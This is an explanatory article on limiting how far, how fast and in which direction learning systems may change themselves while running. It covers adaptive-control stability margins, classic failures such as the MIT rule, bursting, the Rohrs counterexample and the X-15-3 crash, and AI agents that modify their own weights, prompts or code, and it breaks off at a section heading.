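# Limits on how far, how fast and in which direction a learning system may change itself while running

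## What can a running system change about itself, and what can be limited?

Online self-modification is any lasting change that a system makes to its own parameters, memory, instructions or code while running. An aircraft controller that retunes itself in flight does this, as does a neural network that keeps training on live data or an AI agent that rewrites its own prompts. Engineers have studied such changes longest in adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces seven decades of that field and describes its goal as controlling uncertain systems in real time. Machine-learning researchers came to a related problem, which they call continual learning, when they found that networks lose old abilities while acquiring new ones.

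### The feedback loop and the loop around it

Feedback exists wherever two changing systems influence each other. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) give the steam-engine governor of the 1780s as an early engineered example. When the engine speeds up, the governor's spinning balls swing outward and close the throttle, which slows the engine. The engine is the plant, meaning the thing being controlled, the governor is the controller, and the error is the difference between the desired and actual speed. Åström and Murray warn that badly applied feedback can cause oscillation or even runaway.

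A heater shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one extra kilowatt warms a workshop by 0.5 °C in a minute. Once a minute the controller measures the error e, in degrees, and adds k × e kilowatts to the steady power that makes up for heat leaking through the walls (or subtracts, if the room is too warm). The number k is the controller's gain. A minute later the error is

e(next) = (1 − 0.5k) × e.

With k = 1, half the error remains after each minute, so an error of 4 degrees falls to 2, then 1. With k = 5, the error is multiplied by −1.5 each minute, so a room 4 degrees too cold becomes 6 degrees too warm, then 9 too cold. A loop is stable if disturbances die away, as they do at k = 1, and unstable if they grow. For this heater, the boundary is at k = 4.

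The stability margin is how much a loop could change before it became unstable. At k = 1 the gain could rise fourfold, so the gain margin is 4. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011), a standard textbook, also uses a more general distance from instability, the modulus margin, which accounts for timing as well as strength. The book gives 0.5 as a typical minimum for a robust design, which guarantees a gain margin of at least 2. The heater's modulus margin is 0.75 at k = 1 and exactly 0.5 at k = 2.

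Now someone knocks down a wall and doubles the room. A kilowatt warms it by only 0.25 °C a minute, and at k = 1 three-quarters of the error remains each minute instead of half. A fixed controller stays sluggish for good. An adaptive controller has a second, slower loop, which measures how well the first one is performing and adjusts it. For the heater, let r be the fraction of the error that remains after a minute, with 0.5 as the target:

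k(next) = k + γ × (r − 0.5).

The constant γ is the adaptation gain, which sets how strongly an error changes the parameter. With γ = 1, the heater's gain goes from 1 to 1.25, 1.44 and 1.58, and settles towards 2, where the larger room behaves as the smaller one did. The slow loop is also a feedback loop, so it can be unstable. In the original workshop, any γ above 4 makes k swing ever more widely. Landau and colleagues describe the system as a hierarchy, with feedback at the bottom and adaptation above it. In practice, a third level is often added, a monitor that lets adaptation run only when conditions are right.

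Their textbook describes an industrial system similar to the heater, a furnace that dries phosphate at a Moroccan factory. The phosphate enters at 100 to 240 tonnes an hour with 7 to 20% moisture and must leave with about 1.5%. An adaptive controller regulated the furnace significantly better than a standard fixed controller and used less fuel on average.

### Weights, gradients and learning rates

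A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A large language model has billions of them. To train a network, a program compares its output with the desired output and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. The program then computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly, and adjusts each weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

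This is close kin to what the adaptive controller does. Landau and colleagues derive their basic adaptation rule by going down the gradient of the squared prediction error, and arrive at

θ(next) = θ + F × φ × ε,

where θ stands for the parameters, φ for the measurements, ε for the prediction error and F for the adaptation gain. For the simplest network, which only multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, the formula is the ordinary training step and F is the learning rate. Take one weight that ought to be 3 and is currently 1. For an input of 2 the network outputs 2 where the right answer is 6, an error of 4. A gain of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.8. A gain of 0.6 moves it to 5.8, which is further from 3 than where it started. Landau and colleagues ask for a gain below one divided by the squared size of the measurements, which here means below 0.25.

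Catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, can occur in a linear network with only two weights. Suppose both weights equal 1. On task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the network gives. It then trains only on task B, where the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Because the second input is zero, training raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The network now gets task B right, but its answer on task A has changed from 2 to 4. The weights (3, −1) would give the right answer on both tasks, but training on B alone can't reach them because it never changes the second weight.

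### What an AI agent can change

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools, so it can act as well as answer. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes self-modification as a function that takes the current agent, a record of what it did and some feedback, and returns an altered agent. This is like the heater's slow loop, but with more parts that can be adjusted. Most of the examples below come from this survey.

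- Weights. The Self-Challenging Agent writes coding problems for itself, attempts them, and trains on the attempts that succeeded.
- Adapters, which are small trainable add-ons to a model whose main weights stay frozen. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of adapter trains about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million, and removing it restores the original model.
- Memory. Mem0 extracts facts from recent conversation, then adds them to a long-term store, merges them with older entries or deletes what they contradict.
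- Prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Promptbreeder maintains a population of prompts and selects the ones that work better.
- Tools. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, builds up a library of skills by trial and error.
- Code. The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies the Python program that it runs on.
- The update rule itself. Some language models write "self-edits", instructions for their own next round of training, which can include settings such as the learning rate.

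Other papers classify these changes slightly differently. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) sorts self-modification along five axes, including the choice of model and the rule that approves changes. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) divides it into model, memory, tools and workflow. Changes also differ in how long they last. One method in the survey by Gao and colleagues makes a small weight update for a difficult input, then resets the weights.

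Some items on the list are continuous, such as a weight or a learning rate, which can move by a thousandth. Other items, such as a memory entry, a prompt or a program, are discrete and change in whole pieces. Applying half of an edit to a program usually breaks it. Reversing one comparison sign can turn "switch off above 25 degrees" into "switch off below 25 degrees". The number of altered characters is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has changed, so limits on discrete changes are often gates, which are tests that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect.

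A measure of behaviour covers both kinds. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For each possible output, the new model's probability is divided by the old model's, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged over the outputs that the new model produces. Identical models score zero. If the old model answered "yes" and "no" equally often and the new one says "yes" 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.02; at 90% it is 0.37. The old model, which stays fixed, is called the reference model. (Control engineers also use that term for a simulated ideal response.) Because the score is an average, it may hardly change when behaviour flips on one rare input.

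### Scope, rate, direction and budget

For the heater, the reference is the gain of 1 that the technician set and tested. Without limits, the adaptation rule can go wrong in several ways, and no single limit prevents them all.

Suppose the thermometer sticks while the room is too cold. The error never shrinks, r stays at 1, and with γ = 1 the rule adds 0.5 to the gain every minute. After six minutes k reaches 4, the edge of instability. A scope limit sets which parts may change and how far they may end up from the reference. For example, it might let only k change, and only between 0.5 and 2. The gain then stops at 2, and the loop is still stable once someone replaces the thermometer.

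The scope limit doesn't prevent sudden jumps inside the permitted range. If a delivery leaves the door open for a minute and the error grows from 1 degree to 3, r is 3 and the rule gives a gain of 3.5. The scope limit cuts this to 2, which still doubles the gain because of one bad reading. A rate limit bounds the change per update or per unit of time. With a limit of 0.05 a minute, the open door raises the gain only to 1.05. A rate limit alone only delays a harmful change, since the stuck thermometer would still bring k to 4 within an hour. It also slows useful changes. After the room doubles in size, the gain takes 16 minutes to move four-fifths of the way to its new value, compared with six without the limit.

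In a subtler case, a window is left ajar all winter. Errors persist, and the rule responds as it would to a weak heater, raising k to 2 in small steps that satisfy both limits. This uses up half the gain margin. A direction limit forbids changes along certain directions. A single parameter can only go up or down, so here the controller may lower its gain freely but needs a technician's approval to raise it. However, a room that really has grown will stay slow to warm until the technician comes.

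With more parameters, a longer change can do less harm than a shorter one in a different direction. In the two-weight network, the answer on task A depends only on the sum of the weights. A rule that permits only changes which keep this sum constant takes the network from (1, 1) to (3, −1), where it has learned task B and kept task A. This move is 2.8 units long, while the one that destroyed task A is 2 units long, so a scope limit of 2.5 units would have blocked the harmless move and allowed the harmful one.

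A system can also keep updating indefinitely while obeying every limit. If a controller raises a gain by 0.05 and lowers it again ten times, the gain ends where it began, but any of those twenty decisions could have been wrong because they relied on noisy evidence. An adaptation budget is a total allowance that successive updates use up. It can be measured in distance travelled, stability margin or the chance of statistical error. If each accepted update has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a harmful mistake, a budget of 5% allows 50 updates, after which the controller must stop updating until somebody has retested it.

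### Why not forbid change, or allow all of it?

A system that may not change cannot follow a changing world, and one that may change freely can lose what made it work. Gao and colleagues describe the aim of continual learning as a balance between keeping existing knowledge, which that field calls stability, and acquiring new knowledge, which it calls plasticity. (This "stability" is about memory; the control engineer's word is about whether disturbances die away.)

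The same tension appears in the update rules of adaptive control. Recursive least squares, a classical method, lowers its adaptation gain as evidence accumulates. This works well for a plant that never changes, but Landau and colleagues consider it unsuitable for one that does, because new errors count for less and less. The common remedy is a forgetting factor, typically 0.95 to 0.99, which discounts old data at every step and keeps the gain up. But when the plant stays at its target and the measurements carry no information, the method keeps discounting old data and the gain grows without bound. At a factor of 0.95, a hundred such steps multiply the gain by about 169, which makes the learner extremely sensitive to the next disturbance.

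Landau and colleagues also compared the alternatives in simulation, on a plant whose natural frequency dropped from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. A conventional fixed controller performed badly after the change. A fixed controller designed for robustness performed acceptably, but its response before the change was somewhat slower. Adding adaptation to the conventional controller restored the original performance after a transitional period, except for a small new high-frequency oscillation. The plant had some fast behaviour that the adaptation's simplified model left out, which engineers call unmodelled dynamics. Filtering the signals that fed the adaptation removed the oscillation and made the adaptation slightly slower.

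## How can adaptation make a stable system unstable?

The oscillation in that simulation was small, and filtering removed it. But adaptation can also make a plant that is stable by itself oscillate more and more widely until something breaks. Such failures are hard to foresee because they often occur in systems that have been working well. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviewed the best-known cases and argued that confidence in adaptive control depends on explaining them and knowing how to avoid them.

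### The MIT rule

One of the oldest adaptation rules came from engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. Suppose a plant amplifies its input by an unknown factor kp, and the designer wants it to respond as if the factor were km. The controller multiplies the command R by an adjustable gain k. It also simulates the ideal response. Call the plant's output y, the simulated output ym, and the difference between them e. The MIT rule goes down the gradient of the squared error:

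rate of change of k = −g × e × ym,

where g is the adaptation gain. The factor ym is there because the effect of k on the plant's settled output is proportional to ym.

Real plants respond with a lag. Control engineers write a common kind of lag as 1/(s² + as + b), where s stands for taking the rate of change. Written out, the plant obeys

y″ + a × y′ + b × y = kp × k × R,

where y′ is the rate of change of y, y″ is the rate of change of y′, and a and b are positive. A weight on a spring with some friction behaves this way. With k fixed, the plant always settles. Nothing feeds its output back to its input, so there isn't even a loop that could go unstable. The adaptation creates one, since k now depends on y.

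Hold the command constant and let the simulated output settle. Taking the rate of change of both sides of the plant's equation, and putting in the MIT rule for the rate of change of k, gives

e‴ + a × e″ + b × e′ + c × e = 0, with c = g × kp × R × ym.

At the edge of instability the error neither grows nor shrinks, so it follows a steady wave, cos(ωt). Substituting this wave into the equation gives ω² = b and c = a × b. Below that value of c the oscillations die away, and above it they grow. When b = 1 the simulated output settles at km × R, and the condition for stability becomes

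g × km × kp × R² < ab.

(For other values of b it settles at km × R / b, which multiplies the right-hand side by b.)

The command appears squared because a larger command makes the plant respond more strongly to a change in k and also makes the rule change k more for a given error. If a, b, km and kp all equal 1, the adaptation gain must be below 1 for a command of 1 and below 0.25 for a command of 2. If an engineer chooses a gain of 0.5 and tests the system at a command of 1, each cycle of oscillation is about 72% smaller than the one before, and the system looks stable. When someone doubles the command, each cycle becomes two and a half times as large as the last, although the plant and the controller's settings haven't changed. This helps explain why Anderson calls the rule's failure "unpredictable".

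Choosing a smaller g raises the limit but doesn't remove it: at g = 0.01, the system stays stable for commands up to 10. Dividing the update by the squared size of the signal is a more thorough remedy, similar in spirit to the bound that Landau and colleagues place on the adaptation gain. Designers can also keep adaptation much slower than the plant, so that the plant has nearly settled before k changes much.

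### Bursting

Other adaptive controllers estimate the plant's parameters and calculate the control from the estimates. Take a plant whose next output is half its present output plus half its input, y(next) = 0.5y + 0.5u. The controller doesn't know the two halves. It has estimates p and q in their place, and it picks the input that should bring the output to 1 if the estimates are right:

u = (1 − p × y) / q.

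Once the output has settled at 1, the input is also 1, and any estimates p and q that add up to 1 predict the output perfectly. The true values, 0.5 and 0.5, do this, and so do 0.7 and 0.3. The output stays at 1 with either pair, so the controller appears to work equally well. After a disturbance, however, each step multiplies a small deviation from 1 by 0.5 × (1 − p/q). With the true values the multiplier is zero, so the deviation disappears in one step. The multiplier is −0.67 at p = 0.7, −1 at p = 0.75, which is the edge of instability, and −1.5 at p = 0.8, where the deviation grows with each step.

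A slow sensor error is enough to move the estimates that way. If the estimates start at their true values and the sensor reads 0.1 too high, then once the loop has settled, a gradient update with adaptation gain γ raises p by 0.0525γ and q by 0.0475γ. If the sensor later reads 0.1 too low, an update lowers p by 0.0475γ and q by 0.0525γ. The two sensor errors cancel, but p is now 0.005γ above its true value and q is 0.005γ below. Their sum is still 1, so the predictions look as accurate as before and nothing pushes the estimates back.

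Eventually p passes 0.75, and a tiny disturbance starts to grow. The output and input now swing in different proportions, which provides the data needed to distinguish p from q. The estimates move back towards their true values and the oscillation dies away. Once the system is quiet, the estimates start to drift again. Engineers call this bursting. An operator would see long periods of smooth control, interrupted by violent oscillations that seem to stop on their own.

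The problem also occurs beyond this small example. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) constructs a simple bursting scenario for a wide class of estimation algorithms and uses it to derive a bound on their worst-case performance under small perturbations. The scenario requires insufficient excitation, meaning too little variation in the signals from which the algorithm learns.

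The formal requirement is persistency of excitation. In words, during every period of some fixed length, the measurements must contain at least a minimum amount of signal in every direction. In symbols, let φ(τ) be the vector of measurements at time τ, which in the example is (y, u). There must be positive numbers T and α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α × I, with the integral running from t to t + T.

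Here ᵀ turns the column of measurements into a row, so the product is a matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that the integral of (v · φ)² is at least α for every direction v of length 1. (For a controller that works in steps, a sum replaces the integral.) In the quiet periods of the example, φ is always (1, 1), so the integral along the direction (1, −1) is zero however long the period lasts. The estimates drift in this direction.

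Meeting the condition usually requires disturbing the plant slightly, which disrupts the steady output the controller is meant to maintain. A controller that keeps the output steady therefore gives its own estimator little useful data. Alternatives to disturbing the plant include a dead zone, which stops adaptation while errors are small, and leakage, which moves the estimates back towards a default.

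### The Rohrs counterexample

At the end of the 1970s several groups of researchers proved that certain adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that all the proofs assumed the designer knew how many stages of lag separate the plant's input from its output. No designer can know this exactly, because every physical system has unmodelled dynamics. To show what follows, they simulated one of the simplest of these controllers on the plant

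2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The designer knows about only the first factor, which responds on a time scale of about a second. The other factor is a well-damped lag that is roughly fifteen times faster and hardly affects slow movements. The controller adjusts one gain on the command and another, the feedback gain, on the measured output. The feedback gain started at 0.65. If it were held fixed, the loop would be stable for any value from there up to about 17, a gain margin of 26. At that limit the loop would oscillate at 16.1 radians per second, or about two and a half cycles per second.

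Rohrs and colleagues set the adaptation gains to 1 and tried the following commands and disturbances.

| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable within 72 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, but the loop becomes unstable within 560 seconds |
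| 0 | 3 (constant) | output settles for a long time with an error, but the loop becomes unstable within 1,120 seconds |

At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so a correction reinforces the oscillation it was meant to oppose. At that frequency the adaptation acts like an amplifier whose gain keeps rising, and once the total gain around the loop exceeds one, the signals grow very quickly. A command at 8 radians per second doesn't have this effect, because the lag there is smaller.

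The slower failures come from drift. A disturbance in the output also appears in the error, and the update rule multiplies the two. The product of a wave with itself is never negative, so it doesn't average to zero, and the feedback gain rises slowly until the loop fails. The same effect moved the estimates in the bursting example. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance makes failure take four times as long but doesn't prevent it. When Rohrs and colleagues made the neglected dynamics slower and less damped, a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t destabilised the loop in about the same time as the larger one had before. They concluded that engineers should consider the existing algorithms only where a backup controller known to be stable, or some other safety net, could take over.

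In a reply printed directly after the article, Karl Johan Åström didn't dispute the simulations but explained them differently. A constant command carries only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. The two parameters can therefore settle anywhere along a curve, and disturbances push them along it until the gains are too large. A sinusoidal command can determine both parameters. If its frequency is low enough and its amplitude large enough to outweigh high-frequency disturbances, the unmodelled dynamics cause no trouble. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data". Designers who can't choose the command can monitor how informative it is, and add test signals or switch off adaptation when it isn't informative enough.

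This accounts well for the runs with a constant command. It accounts less well for the first run, where the command was a constant plus a wave, which counts as exciting by the usual measure but still destabilised the loop. Rohrs and colleagues themselves note that the excitation has to be strong at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate, and that even then the tolerance for modelling errors may be extremely small. Åström's proviso about frequency amounts to the same requirement. The two sides therefore largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much it proves.

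Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and includes it among the failures that have since been resolved. The same review also discusses the more general idea that a model identified from a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A change that looks right under the current model can therefore take the controller outside that range. For example, a first-order model describes Rohrs's plant well enough at a feedback gain of 0.65 but predicts no instability at any higher gain, whereas the plant actually becomes unstable above 17.

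The counterexample shows that a stability proof for one assumed plant can fail for a plant that differs only in its fast behaviour, but not that every adaptive controller must fail this way. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later derived robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose whole state the controller can measure, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*. Their method keeps the adjustable parameters within a boundary so that the parameters can't drift indefinitely.

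### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew between 1959 and 1968. A fixed controller suited it badly because the plane's tail surfaces were powerful in dense air and almost useless at the edge of space. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, therefore had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It raised its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

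This worked on many flights. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the plane responded to its pilot in nearly the same way at almost all aerodynamic flight conditions, and the designers hadn't needed accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics. One serious weakness was that the controller's gain sometimes rose above the critical value. When it did, imperfections in the mechanical parts and saturation in the electronics made the plane's motions grow. According to the report, pilots also generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the adaptive gain compensated, which was useful but could hide a fault.

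On November 15, 1967, the X-15-3 went into a spin near Mach 5 and broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control to have had a fatal accident. Popular accounts often give the controller a central role in the crash. In The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the controller makes the falling plane oscillate, and aerodynamic forces then tear it apart. *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007) cites the crash as an example of the disastrous consequences of early controllers whose stability nobody had proved.

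In a later NASA analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstructed the flight second by second. A minute after release, an electric motor in an experiment on the right wing began to arc, which disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. The motor was an ordinary commercial part that had worked at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for the thin air where it failed (NASA, 2015). Malfunction lights came on in the cockpit. Adams switched the main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and the instrument didn't clearly indicate which mode it was in. During a planned manoeuvre, the plane began to drift slowly to the right.

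Ground control had noisy data and several reports of faults, but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Almost three minutes after release, Adams took direct control of the small rockets that steer the plane at high altitude. The evidence suggests that he then misread the attitude instrument as if it were in its normal mode and, under an extremely high workload, forgot to disengage the MH-96. Fifty-six seconds later he reported a spin. The plane made three turns and came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. The MH-96 did not go into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, until seven seconds after the spin ended. The plane began to break up 17 seconds later.

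In this sequence the adaptive controller can't have started the emergency, since the plane had already spun before the limit cycle began. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the final destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle, and note that the controller was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. They judge that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also emphasise how failures of power, flight control and instruments shaped the pilot's decisions. The original investigation had also suspected vertigo, as Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* recounts, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had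 affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

The accident resembles the theoretical failures only in part. As with the MIT rule, a gain that suited one condition could be dangerous in another. In the thin air at high altitude, the MH-96 raised its gains to their maximum to make up for the lack of aerodynamic control, and the plane then fell back into air where its control surfaces were effective again. But the limit cycle depended on saturation, which the linear equations above leave out. NASA's analysts predicted it with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper technique for nonlinear oscillations that has largely fallen out of use. Jeb Orr, one of the analysts, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

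In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used a computer model of the X-15 to test whether a better adaptive controller could have saved the plane. They modeled the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading and entered a spinning dive, and the controller went into a limit cycle. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings before the spin, or the recovery from the spin.

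They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It combined a conventional controller, tuned for ten points along the planned path, with an adaptive part that accounted for the limits of the control surfaces and kept its own parameters bounded. With the same fault, the new controller completed the manoeuvre almost as well as it did with no fault, even though the damaged surface could deliver only the equivalent of 6 degrees of movement instead of 30.

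Dydek concluded from this work that with modern controllers every one of the nearly 200 flights would have ended safely. The simulation can't support so strong a claim. The simulated fault was a guess at what the arcing might have done, and the simulated pilot was a simple algorithm that steered towards the planned speed and altitude. The simulation therefore left out the chance that a pilot would misread an instrument or have to decide whether to trust one. The later journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is more careful and describes how the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

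## How much stability margin can adaptation be allowed to use?

The X-15-3 normally flew with almost no gain margin because its adaptive controller worked at the edge of instability. Engineers can instead treat a loop's margin as an adaptation budget, measuring it before adaptation starts and deciding how much of it adaptation may use. This requires expressing the margin and the changes that use it up in the same unit.

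### Gain, phase and delay

The gain margin covers errors in strength, but timing errors can also destabilise a loop. Engineers measure a returning wave's lag in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle, so the half-cycle lag in Rohrs's simulations is 180 degrees. The phase margin is the extra lag that would bring the loop to the edge of instability, measured at the frequency where a wave goes round the loop without growing or shrinking. The delay margin is that extra lag expressed as time.

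Suppose the heater's thermometer shows the temperature from a minute ago. At k = 2, the next error is the current error minus the previous one, so an error of 4 degrees gives the sequence 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, which repeats forever. At k = 1, the loop stays stable with readings that are two minutes old, but not three. Doubling the gain therefore cuts the delay margin from over two minutes to one, and it also halves the gain margin.

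A loop can have comfortable gain and phase margins and still be fragile. Halsey, in *Robust Stability in a Classical and Modern Context*, notes that each margin measures the distance to instability in only one direction. Suppose that a wave at some frequency travels around the loop and returns with 80% of its strength and 160 degrees late. At that frequency, a 25% rise in gain or 20 degrees of extra lag would be harmless alone, but together they would bring the loop to the edge of instability.

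### A distance between controllers

The generalised stability margin covers all such combinations. For a loop with one input and one output, it is

b(P, C) = the smallest value, over all frequencies, of |1 + PC| / (√(1 + |P|²) × √(1 + |C|²)).

Here P and C are complex numbers that describe how the plant and the controller change the size and timing of a wave at each frequency, and the bars denote absolute value. At the edge of instability, PC equals −1 at some frequency, which makes b zero. If the loop is unstable, b is defined to be zero. The largest possible value of b is 1.

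Suppose a water tank's level rises at a rate equal to the inflow, so the plant is P = 1/s. The controller sets the inflow to a gain times the error in the level. With a gain of 1, the numerator of the stability margin formula equals the plant's factor in the denominator at every frequency. The two cancel, leaving a margin of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

To measure a change from controller C0 to controller C1, calculate

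|C1 − C0| / (√(1 + |C0|²) × √(1 + |C1|²))

at each frequency and take the largest value. This is the ν-gap (nu-gap), provided that the pair also passes a test that counts how often a certain curve winds round the origin. If the pair fails, the ν-gap is 1.

The stability margin b(P, C0) and the ν-gap between the old and new controllers are now in the same unit. If the gap is less than the margin, the new controller keeps the loop stable, and the new margin is at least the old margin minus the gap. *Safe adaptive controller changes based on reference model adjustments* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2003) takes this result from Vinnicombe and uses a finer version that compares margin and gap separately at each frequency.

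For the tank, starting from a gain of 1, the figures are as follows.

| New gain | Distance from gain 1 | Guaranteed margin | Actual margin | Delay that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0 | already not stable |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.391 | 0.447 | 3.1 seconds |
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.391 | 0.447 | 0.79 seconds |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.16 seconds |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.016 seconds |

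Moving to a gain of 2 uses 0.316 units of stability margin and is safe. Moving to a gain of 0 uses the whole margin, and the loop does lose its stability, because the controller no longer responds to the level. Here the test accepts exactly the gains that keep the loop stable, which are the positive ones. For most plants the test is more cautious, so a controller that fails it may still keep the loop stable.

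The classical margins don't show the danger at high gain. The tank has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees at every positive gain, yet at a gain of 100 a delay of 16 milliseconds is enough to destabilise it. Low gains are also fragile, because if the level has a slight tendency to run away by itself, a weak controller can't hold it.

A scope limit should measure distance from a fixed, tested controller. If the gain moves from 1 to 2, back to 1 and up to 2 again, the three changes add up to 0.949, which is more than the original margin. But the tank's margin depends only on the present gain, which is still 0.316 from the tested gain.

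The margin b depends on the units. If the engineer measures the level in centimetres instead of metres, the plant becomes 100/s and the controller's gain 0.01. The margin falls from 0.707 to 0.01, although nothing physical has changed. Engineers therefore scale the signals before computing b. Halsey proves that the best scaling gives a margin β equal to the smallest value of |1 + PC| / (1 + |PC|), and relates β to the classical margins. A given β guarantees a gain margin of at least (1 + β)/(1 − β) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin β.

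Control engineers usually express gains in decibels (dB), where 6 dB is a factor of about 2 and 20 dB is a factor of 10. A stability margin of 0.259 guarantees a gain margin of 4.6 dB and a phase margin of 30 degrees. One of the US Air Force's requirements for piloted aircraft was nearly the same, at 4.5 dB and 30 degrees.

### Models that fit only one controller

These calculations assume that the engineer knows the plant. An adaptive controller has only a model, which may fit the plant under some controllers but not others, as with Rohrs's plant. Anderson illustrates this with two plants, 1/(s + 1) and 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), the second of which has an extra lag of a tenth of a second.

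At a gain of 1, both loops settle smoothly at half the commanded value, and their responses are so similar that an engineer could reasonably use the simpler plant as a model of the other. At a gain of 100, the model predicts a phase margin of 91 degrees and a fast response without overshoot. The real loop has a phase margin of only 20 degrees, overshoots its final value by 58% and rings at five cycles per second.

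Systems that behave very differently without feedback can also become almost identical with it. Given a constant input, the output of 1/s rises forever while that of 1/(s + 1) levels off, but with feedback at a gain of 100, the two loops behave almost identically.

Lecchini and colleagues include the model's error in the budget. They call a controller change safe if it comes with a guaranteed bound on the stability margin of the real loop. Let P be the real plant and P0 the model, identified while controller C0 was running. The number ε is a bound on the mismatch between the real and modelled loops, as a fraction of the modelled margin. The designer chooses α, the fraction of that margin that the change may use up. If the new controller also stabilises the model, then at every frequency

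distance from C0 to C1 ≤ (α − ε) × margin of the model with C0

guarantees

margin of the real plant with C1 ≥ (1 − α) × margin of the model with C0.

For example, suppose the modelled margin is 0.5, the designer allows a loss of 60%, and the model's error is 20%. The controller may then move by at most 0.2, and the real loop keeps a margin of at least 0.2. If the error were 60%, the controller couldn't move. Better identification therefore allows larger changes with the same guaranteed margin.

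When the desired controller is too far from the present one, Lecchini and colleagues aim for a response between the present and desired responses. Some controller always gives the model exactly that response. The designer installs it, repeats the calculation, and identifies a new model when the controller can't be moved any further using the present one. In their simulated example, the plant had four internal states, the model had two, and α was 0.7. The desired controller violated the safety condition everywhere except at low frequencies. They found an intermediate controller that satisfied the condition, then simplified it from six internal states to two while keeping the change safe.

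A safe controller change doesn't necessarily improve the loop. The later journal version, *A model reference approach to safe controller changes* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2006), shows that the real loop is certain to move closer to the goal only under stricter conditions, including that its distance from the goal is greater than the identification error. When the loop is closer than that, they can guarantee only that the worst case improves.

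Anderson's review also covers a related approach called windsurfing. The engineer starts with a slow, cautious controller, fits a model to data collected under it, and uses the model to design a slightly faster controller. The engineer continues until the real response starts to differ from the prediction, then collects new data and fits a new model. With Anderson's second plant, raising the gain from 1 to 10 would produce an overshoot of 14%, where the simple model predicts none. The engineer could then find the missing lag from the new data before trying a gain of 100.

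Sometimes a new model implies that any faster controller would leave too little margin, and the system should then abandon the goal. For example, if the tank's valve responds a tenth of a second late, any gain above 15.7 makes the loop unstable. A goal that requires a gain of 20 is then out of reach for this kind of controller, however good the model. In adaptive control the plant isn't known exactly at the start, so nobody can be sure in advance that the goal is attainable, and a rule that never abandons it could keep raising the gain until the loop failed.

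The analysis so far treats the controller as fixed between changes. A continuously adapting controller is nonlinear, so its stability margin can depend on the size of the disturbances, much as the MIT rule's stability depended on the size of the command. *Adaptive control and robustness in the gap metric* constructs adaptive controllers with a nonzero margin for certain classes of plant, but that margin may shrink as disturbances and uncertainty about the plant's parameters grow.

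### The Space Launch System's adaptive controller

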